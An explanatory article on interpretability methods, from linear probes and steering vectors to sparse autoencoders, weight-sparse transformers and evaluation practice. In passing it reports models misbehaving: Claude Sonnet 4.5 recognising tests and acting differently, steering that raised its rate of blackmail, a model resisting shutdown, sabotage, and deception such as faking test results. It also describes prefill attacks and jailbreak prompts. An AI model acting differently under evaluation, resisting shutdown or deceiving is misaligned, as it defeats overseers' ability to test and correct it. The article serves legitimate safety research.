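# Choosing between simple and sophisticated methods in neural network interpretability

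## The methods on offer and the dispute over them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training objective, but not what it learns. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them why a chatbot refuses one request and grants another. Researchers have developed a range of methods for finding out. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because tests of outward behaviour can miss a fault that appears only in situations nobody thought to test.

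The methods differ enormously in how much work they take. A researcher can read a model's written reasoning in an afternoon, while years of work have not yet produced a near-complete account of how a large model computes its answers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers should begin with the simpler methods and move on only when those fail. Within days, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended pursuing the more demanding methods for what they might eventually reveal, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

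### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the list that came in. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation at layer $\ell$ as a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

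$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial list of numbers representing the token, and the other terms are what the attention heads and MLPs added. Because the activation is the sum of these terms, researchers can work out how much each component contributed to it.

Researchers first tried to read activations one number at a time, with each number coming from a neuron, a single unit of a layer. They found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they turned to directions. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation. To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the activation's *projection* onto the direction.

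Suppose activations had three entries instead of several thousand, and the direction for "this text is in French" were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A French sentence produces the activation (2, 1, −1). Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0. An English sentence produces (0.5, −1, 3), with a projection of 0.3 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.5. The concept is spread over the first two entries, and the third doesn't affect the projection, even though it is the largest number in the English activation. Researchers can also use the same direction to change what the network computes. Adding three times the direction to the English activation gives (2.3, 1.4, 3), whose projection is 2.5. If the network's later layers use this direction, they will now process the English sentence much as they would French text.

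The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts in this way. In the strong version, every concept has a direction, so an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues find good support only for the weak version, in which some concepts have directions and others have more complicated shapes. They also caution that even if intervening on a direction makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing them, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

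If the directions that represent concepts all had to be at right angles, an activation of 4,000 numbers could hold at most 4,000 concepts. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks store many more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. For instance, two dimensions can hold three concepts if their directions point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values picks out the right concept. The rule still works when two concepts are present, but when all three are, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together, which is roughly true of text, since a sentence about Venetian glass seldom also concerns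 file handling in Python.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to use a separate one for each.

### The methods in rising order of complexity

*Black-box* methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* methods use its activations or weights, which outsiders cannot obtain for most commercial models.

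The simplest black-box method is to read a transcript of what the model wrote and guess, in ordinary words, why it behaved as it did. For reasoning models, the transcript includes the chain of thought, which is the working text the model generates before its answer. The guess can be wrong even when the text is clear, because a model can generate a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match the computation behind the answer.

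Prompting means changing the text a model receives and observing how its behaviour changes. Developers can use it to control a model, for example by adding a standing instruction not to help with weapons. A researcher who suspects that one ambiguous sentence caused a problem can also test this by rewriting the sentence and running the model again. In a variant called a prefill attack, the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

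A researcher with access to activations can fit a *linear probe*. They collect activations from labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false, and find the direction and cut-off point that best separate the two groups. The probe then scores any new activation by projecting it onto that direction, as in the French example. A high score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it.

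A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations as it runs, to change its behaviour. The method can take only a few steps. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic researchers kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested. They recorded its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on one saying that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference between the two from its activations during the evaluation. This procedure does not require explaining why the vector works.

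Probes and steering vectors both require someone to name the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that takes in activations from a large body of text, with no labels attached. Its encoder converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from $z$. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

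where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$ and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The product is a dictionary of directions, together with a short list, for any given activation, of the dictionary units that are active. Each unit is a *latent*, and the hope is that each latent stands for one concept. Latents come without names. A person or a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a description.

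*Transcoders* are similar to SAEs, but where an SAE reconstructs its input activation, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Both do this through a few active latents. A transcoder's latents therefore approximate a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. To find one, some researchers collect prompts that all exercise one skill, then search for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that still reproduces the model's performance on them. An *attribution graph* starts from a single prompt. Researchers use trained transcoders to trace which latents fed into which others as the model produced the next token, and draw the result as a network of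 arrows. Both circuits and attribution graphs need to be tested for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers do this by intervening on the parts in question and checking whether behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Barez and colleagues note that most current circuit methods explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to explain this way.

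All these methods study a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to train a network so that people can understand it. In OpenAI's *weight-sparse* transformers, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that the researchers then pruned the network to the smallest circuit that could still perform each of a set of simple algorithmic tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that these circuits are roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks of comparable quality. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually. However, the sparse network is not the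 one in use. To connect the two, the OpenAI researchers experimented with "bridges", linear maps that convert the activations of an ordinary model into those of a sparse one and back.

*Singular learning theory* (SLT), the most mathematical item on the list, is a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different parameter settings give the same function, as happens in neural networks. Researchers use a network's weights and a sample of data to compute the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which measures the effective complexity of the solution the network has reached. They often compute it for snapshots taken during training, where a sudden change can mark when the network moved from one kind of solution to another. Two models with the same training loss can have different LLCs. The LLC alone does not identify any particular concept or circuit in the network.

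### Three senses of "simple"

The ranking above goes mainly by effort, and effort is only one of the things that people in this dispute mean by "simple".

A method can be simple in the sense that it takes little computing power and little of the researcher's time. Google DeepMind's team also counts complexity as a burden, because each extra component adds a setting to tune and more code that could contain bugs, and every trial on the largest models is slow and expensive.

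A method can also be simple in the sense that it relies on few assumptions. Reading the chain of thought does badly by this measure, because it requires assuming that the written reasoning reflects the computation. Using a linear probe requires assuming that the researcher has named the right property and that the property lies along one direction. An SAE needs no list of properties, but its design assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions. Gao claims that weight-sparse training has an advantage of this kind, despite the compute it requires, because the networks are flexible enough that researchers can start with few preconceptions about what they will find inside.

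A method can also be simple in its result, meaning that the explanation it produces is easy to understand. Gao uses the word in this sense when he writes of "increasingly simple" circuits. He says that a person can often fully understand one of them with a day's work, although producing it required training a special network from scratch. A steering vector, by contrast, may take minutes to compute, but it consists of thousands of numbers that no one can understand by looking at them.

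Two researchers can agree on every fact about a method and still disagree about whether it is simple, because they can mean different things by the word. Google DeepMind's team recommends trying the simplest methods first, a rule it calls *method minimalism*. It mainly means the methods that take little time and few resources to try.

How much effort a method takes depends on what researchers already have. Training cross-layer transcoders for a large model takes a lot of work, but once they are trained, producing an attribution graph for a new prompt takes little. Google DeepMind's team makes this point and says that researchers who already have the transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. Someone who can reach a model only through a chat window, however, cannot use even a linear probe.

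### How the dispute arose

The high hopes for SAEs grew out of the problem of superposition. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from May 2023 by one of Anthropic's founders, presented superposition as the first problem to solve and described the larger goals that solving it would make feasible. Anthropic published its first major SAE results later that year, on a small model. By mid-2024 researchers were training SAEs on models with billions of parameters.

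Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It hoped to break any activation down into readable parts, which would have made much other interpretability work easier. The team tracked progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active latents, but later concluded that it had learned little from these scores about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from comparisons on concrete tasks, and by early 2025 those results looked poor. According to Nanda, SAEs performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knew which concept to detect or manipulate, but worked well for generating hypotheses that nobody had thought of. The team gave SAE research a lower priority.

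Some critics doubted mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, noted that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes and argued that no one was likely to compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, published that November, gave supporters new evidence because they contained circuits that people could read in full, though only in small models and for simple tasks.

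The two manifestos of December 2025 differ more in tone than in content. Google DeepMind's team considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, and asks researchers to judge their work by *proxy tasks*, objective tasks on today's models that track progress toward a goal nobody can yet test directly. It wants the field to treat ambitious work as one bet among several, but does not call that work useless or ask anyone to stop it. The team says it would be "fantastic" if reverse-engineering, SLT or anything similar produced a complicated method that verifiably worked. Gao replies that full understanding is worth a large bet, though he concedes that it may be impossible. He argues that some questions about a model, such as whether it is scheming against its developers, are hard to settle from behaviour alone. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones, and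 thinks a fix is more likely to keep working on them if people know why it works.

Both sides want empirical feedback but disagree about what should count as success. Google DeepMind's team would judge reverse-engineering, like everything else, by how much it helps with tasks. Gao would test the explanation itself by replacing part of the network's computation with what the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs as before. He admits that every existing method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which is why the field uses looser ones.

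Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), also a reply to the DeepMind team, defends research with no practical aim on the grounds that neural networks give science its first chance to take apart a second example of intelligence. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) are closer to the pragmatic side in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose judging interpretability by whether its findings support concrete decisions outside the field, while leaving room for exploratory work.

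## Setting the task, the baselines and the order of trial

Whether a complex method is worth the extra effort depends on the task and on how well a simpler method would have done it, so the choice of task comes before the choice of method.

### From a goal to a proxy task

Most goals of interpretability research concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Google DeepMind's team therefore narrows a broad aim to a specific goal, which it calls a North Star, then looks for a proxy task it can attempt on current models. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the broad aim was to measure how well future models will behave. Models that recognise tests spoil this measurement, so the North Star was to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. The proxy task was to find a current model that acts differently during tests and suppress that behaviour.

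To check a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would make them more confident that they had made progress toward the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need another task. Lie detection shows how hard this check can be to pass. Researchers can easily collect activations from a model instructed to say false things, but a detector that does perfectly on them may be useless on a model that lies without being told to. Natural examples would be better, such as a model that denies having faked the results of a software test, but researchers would still have to establish that the model was deceptive rather than confused. The team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples are found.

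A proxy task may also need conditions that look artificial. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. In their proxy task, every training example contained the cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. This ruled out the obvious simple method, cleaning the data, because it would not be available in the real case. Any such condition needs a similar justification, because a researcher could also use one to exclude a baseline that would have won.

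The reconstruction score that the team used for SAEs in 2024 fails the check. An SAE with no error would have been a great success, but that seemed highly unrealistic. The team did not know what a smaller but still substantial error meant, or how low the error had to fall before SAEs became useful for anything.

The team learned more from testing a concrete prediction, which turned out to be mostly false. If each latent stands for a concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents should cope better with unfamiliar data than one that uses the whole activation.

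Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated that an SAE can rebuild activations well and still have a poor dictionary. They scored reconstruction by explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always produced the average would score 0. The researchers made artificial activations, each 100 numbers long, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. The most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000, to imitate the uneven frequency of concepts in text. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

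All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones, because explained variance averages the error over all activations, and a direction that appears once in 300,000 of them hardly affects the average. This score is therefore least informative for someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

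The artificial data are simpler than real activations because the directions occur independently. Results also depend heavily on the SAE's design. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, which explained about 67% of the variance, recovered 3 out of 3,200.

### Overfitting to the proxy

A good proxy task can become a bad one once researchers optimise for it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind's team describes a lie detector that responds only to open admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". If the benchmark consists mostly of such admissions, the detector will score very well but still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could score well and fail at the real goal, to test it on a different kind of data,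 and to replace the proxy task when it no longer tracks the North Star. The advice is sensible, but it depends on someone thinking of the right kind of failure.

The Sonnet 4.5 work shows how easily this problem can arise. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave more often. If the researchers had tuned their steering vectors to produce as much misbehaviour as possible, the result would have revealed little about how the model normally behaves. They needed to tune the vectors only to suppress awareness of the test, and then measure the rate of misbehaviour. But several vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without making it resort to blackmail, so the researchers had to investigate further. Trying more vectors increases the risk of choosing one for its effect on misbehaviour. One safeguard is to add random vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour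 rises just as much.

### Whether a task can measure understanding

Google DeepMind's team argues that a falsifiable prediction can itself be the proxy task. They are answering a common objection that proxy tasks are narrow, and that chasing scores on them will crowd out the understanding that interpretability is supposed to provide. For example, someone who claims that a model's refusals depend on a single direction can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers who think they know why a model deceived a user can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would have prevented it.

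Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin used a prediction in this way when they studied what reasoning models learn in training. They first compared, token by token, the predictions of a reasoning model with those of the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and backtrack to an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. They concluded that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do it. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

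The team also requires that such predictions not be stated purely in interpretability's own concepts. It considers "this latent appears to represent awareness of being tested" weaker evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often", which would matter even to someone with no interest in latents.

When a prediction succeeds, other explanations may also predict the same result. The reply also does not fully answer one version of the objection, that having to think of a task early on may steer people away from good ideas. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 steering work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations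 that seemed to correspond to it. They arrived at a definite task only after finding this direction, when they tested whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this approach works for Lindsey, and attributes his success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

### A fair comparison

Researchers who develop interpretability methods often compare them only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". If the aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests, researchers should compare an SAE-based technique with a carefully written prompt and with a small amount of fine-tuning, which a developer would otherwise use. They should judge the technique by how much it adds to methods that require no knowledge of the model's internals.

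Even with the right baselines, a researcher can easily put more effort into the new method. Suppose someone compares an SAE-based classifier with a linear probe. Both should get the same labelled examples, including any the researcher uses to choose latents, and the same opportunity for tuning. The probe's settings include which layer to read, whether to use the last token or an average over all tokens, and how strongly to penalise large weights. If the researcher tries twenty versions of the SAE classifier and a single default probe, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that several apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared once they built stronger baselines.

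Researchers need to split the data into three parts. They fit the probe's direction on the training set. When each activation consists of several thousand numbers, a probe can almost always separate a thousand training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so its training score is useless as evidence. Researchers use the validation set to choose among versions of each method, and the test set only once, at the end, to compare the chosen versions.

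Choosing the best version of a method by its test-set score can make it appear better than an equally accurate baseline. Suppose a new method has ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 200 examples. By chance, each measured score will typically be off by about 2.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average. A baseline with the same true accuracy, tried only once, will score about 80% on average, so the new method will appear to win by about four points. In practice, the versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

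The comparison should include an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, whose data differ in kind from the training data, because a safety tool will almost certainly encounter cases that its developers did not foresee. For example, a probe for false statements that was trained on sentences about geography might be applied to statements about medicine, or to long conversations rather than single sentences. The researcher should fix every setting before looking at the OOD results. Otherwise the OOD set becomes another validation set, and its results no longer show how well the method works on new data.

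Testing on one dataset is not enough, because methods that do well on one often do badly on the next. Suppose a new method's scores differ from the baseline's by 6, −1, 2, −3 and 1 points on five datasets. The average gain is 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +5, so the results are compatible with either a useful gain or a loss. A researcher who tested only the first dataset would report a gain of 6 points. Adding thousands of test examples to each dataset would not help much, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the datasets.

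Orgad and colleagues also want to know whether a finding still holds when the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), model size or architecture changes, and whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. For example, a steering vector that stops a model from lying by making it incoherent should not count as a success.

How strict this needs to be depends on the researcher's claim. Someone who claims to have a better method has to show that it outperforms the alternatives. Venhoff and Arcuschin made a claim about what reasoning models learn, so it mattered little whether their token-by-token comparison was the best way to find the idea.

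### Random networks and random dictionaries

Comparisons with baselines show whether a complex method is useful, but not whether its output reflects anything the network learned. To test that, researchers can apply the method to a control with the learning removed and see how much its scores fall.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of the models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before any training. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

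They then measured how interpretable the latents were. A language model saw only a machine-written description of a latent and passages with certain words marked, and judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest Pythia model and were further apart for the smallest ones. In a control, each word received a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the network had no consistent information about words. The control's scores were close to chance, so the measure does detect something.

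An SAE trained on a random network apparently detects mostly individual words. A random network still processes the word "trainers" in a similar way each time, so an SAE can assign a latent to it, and "the word trainers" is then an accurate description. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of network by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from early to late layers in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. So SAEs did find more abstract features in the trained networks, but the average interpretability score did not reflect this.

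Korznikov and colleagues kept the network intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one control, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder's weights, which determine when each latent is active. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). They trained ordinary SAEs and controls on the same data with the same settings.

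The results below come from one SAE design at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and are averaged over three seeds. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without affecting other facts about it.

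| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder. The abstract's claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Its figures for probing and editing come from different controls, and no single control in the table equals the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers the researchers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

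The nearly random decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a given random one, so each latent has plenty of room to learn. The control with a fully random decoder is a cleaner test, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. It came close on probing, probably because with 73,728 latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

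The same experiments also exposed a weakness in the editing score. On another model, Llama 3 8B, one control explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing can get about half the maximum score. Readers could not tell this from the SAE's 0.527 alone.

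Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train all three controls alongside it, repeat the runs with several seeds, and report the gap between the SAE and its controls separately for each measure. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and leave open whether SAEs are worth using. In practice, researchers should compare a method's score with that of its random control, because finding that 90% of latents are interpretable means little if the figure for a random version is 88%.

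### The order of trial

Once there is a task and a fair way to score it, method minimalism means trying the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind's team suggests spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate. For a question about why a model did something, the natural starting point is to read its chain of thought, form a guess, and test the guess by changing the prompt. Prefill attacks take little more effort, and steering vectors and probes come next. The team argues for this order because quick methods produce more insight per hour of work. It adds that standard methods often solve new problems when researchers try them. In its study of why a model resisted being shut down, reading the chain of thought and prompting were enough.

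Quick methods can lead researchers to stop too early, because they soon produce a plausible answer. A chain of thought, for example, nearly always contains some reason for what the model did. The team no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, since both can mislead. It puts more trust in evidence from several sources and in serious attempts to prove an explanation wrong. In practice this means writing down at least one rival explanation and finding an experiment that would turn out differently depending on which is right. If a model sabotaged a task because it misread an instruction, clarifying the instruction should stop the sabotage, but if it had some other aim, the sabotage should continue at least some of the time.

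If the simple methods fail, the next step is to find out why before building anything new. If a probe does well on held-out data but badly on an OOD test, it has probably learned a shortcut, such as the topic or length of the text, and more varied training data may fix it. If it does badly on held-out data too, the labels may be too few or unreliable, or the property may be easier to read at another layer. The model may also represent the property in a form that no single direction captures, which a researcher can check quickly with a small non-linear classifier. None of these problems calls for an SAE, which becomes a natural choice when nobody can say what to label.

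When diagnosis does reveal a gap in the existing methods, the team advises refining them, testing the refined version against the originals, and only then working on raising the score. A researcher who skips the diagnosis may build something to fix a problem that the simple method didn't have.

The team also sets time limits for a different purpose, which is to make people decide whether to continue a project that could otherwise drift for months. When it explores a new research direction without a definite task, it aims to know within two weeks whether the direction is promising. It calls this target ambitious and says the right length depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are. During that time people can follow their curiosity, but every few days they should stop and ask what the main idea is. At the end they look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have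 found, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they cannot find one, the team recommends dropping the direction or granting a single extension with its own time limit.

### Counting the costs

A complex method that performs slightly better than a simple one may still be the wrong choice once the extra resources it needs are counted. If a model's activations at one layer contain 3,584 numbers, a linear probe needs one weight for each number and a threshold, or 3,585 parameters. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs an encoder with 3,584 × 16,384 weights and a decoder of the same size. Together they have about 117 million weights, nearly 33,000 times as many parameters as the probe.

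The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B were larger. Each had about 340 million weights, with activations of 2,304 numbers and 73,728 latents, and took around 12 hours to train on one A100, a processor common in AI research. Most laboratories can afford that, but the total time grows with the number of settings to explore. Trying five levels of sparsity takes 60 hours at one layer and would take 1,560 hours at all 26 layers of the model. Fitting a probe to a thousand labelled examples usually takes seconds once the activations are available, so trying every layer is easy.

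Researchers can use one SAE for many tasks. If an SAE takes 12 hours to train and serves a hundred tasks, that is about seven minutes of training per task. For some open models, including Gemma 2, trained SAEs are free to download. Researchers still have to choose latents for each task and check that they mean what their descriptions suggest. That checking takes labelled examples, which are also the main thing a probe needs. An SAE therefore saves the most labelling in exploratory work, where a researcher wants to see what the SAE's dictionary contains and has no particular property in mind.

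In production, the difference in computation between a probe and an SAE is smaller than a developer might expect from their parameter counts. For each token, a probe requires 3,584 multiplications and the full encoder of the 16,384-latent SAE requires about 59 million. A model with nine billion weights requires roughly nine billion, so running the encoder at one layer adds less than 1% to the computation. A developer who needs only one latent from a standard SAE can compute that latent alone, which takes as much computation as a probe. TopK designs don't allow this, because the developer has to compute every latent to find which are largest.

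The greater burden is often on people's time. Someone has to tune an SAE's extra settings, debug its code and understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Orgad and colleagues point out that interpretability tools require a thorough knowledge of model internals and specialised software, and that people outside the field rarely adopt them if something simpler is available. Some of the work also has to be repeated when developers retrain a model, because its activations change. They can refit a probe by running the labelled examples through the new model, but they may have to train a new SAE and work out again which latents to use.

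## Detecting a property that can be named in advance

Detection allows the most direct comparison between simple and complex methods. A developer names a property, such as harmful intent in a user's request, collects examples with and without it, and builds a classifier to recognise it in new text. The classifier is easy to score, and a linear probe is the obvious baseline.

### Two kinds of probe

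A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a probability $p$ that the property is present:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The probe projects the activation onto its direction $w$ and adds a constant $b$, which sets the cut-off point. The function $\sigma$ converts the resulting score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\ln(\text{probability given to the correct label})$, usually with a penalty on large weights. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. For instance, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the example is harmful, so the loss is 0.13 if it is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless.

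A *k-sparse SAE probe* applies the same formula to a few latents instead of the whole activation. The researcher runs every training activation through the SAE's encoder, which gives a list of latents $z$ for each example. For each latent $i$, they compute its average value over the positive examples, $m_i^{+}$, and over the negative examples, $m_i^{-}$. They then take the size of the gap between the two averages:

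$$d_i = \left| m_i^{+} - m_i^{-} \right|$$

They keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fit a linear probe to only those. On Gemma 2 9B, a 16-sparse SAE probe has 17 fitted parameters, compared with 3,585 for an ordinary linear probe.

Most of the studies below score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

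### Why SAE probes might generalise better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, and enough data removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout one kind of data but not outside it, while the true signal holds everywhere.

A linear probe can combine thousands of weak cues, some of them spurious, while a probe with only a few latents has to leave most cues out. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each. A sparse probe would then pick out those latents and ignore the rest. The team expected this to give it an advantage over a linear probe on OOD tests. They didn't expect it to win on familiar data, because a linear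 probe learns its direction from labelled examples, whereas an SAE learns its latents without labels.

### DeepMind's harmful-intent study

In March 2025, the team reported its test of this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

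The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful prompts. They also placed harmful-looking text inside some innocent requests, such as a request to count its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent requests that did not appear in training.

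Probes worked most reliably at layer 20, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. With more latents, SAE probes fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but their scores dropped on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite. The post is inconsistent about how many latents were enough. The figure is about 20 in its summary, but in its results section five or more closed most of the gap.

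One possible reason was that the team had trained the SAEs on ordinary text formatted to look like chat, rather than on real conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did no better.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This shows how much useful information the SAE loses, without restricting the probe to a few latents. The table gives the drop in performance compared with a probe on the original activations.

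| SAE | Training | Test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The lost information hardly mattered on familiar data but mattered much more on the OOD set. If these are differences in AUROC, the original SAE lowered the score there from 0.999 to about 0.95.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them. An SAE may also have latents for spurious cues, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the true signal over those cues. They suspect a mixture of these explanations and do not claim to know which matters most.

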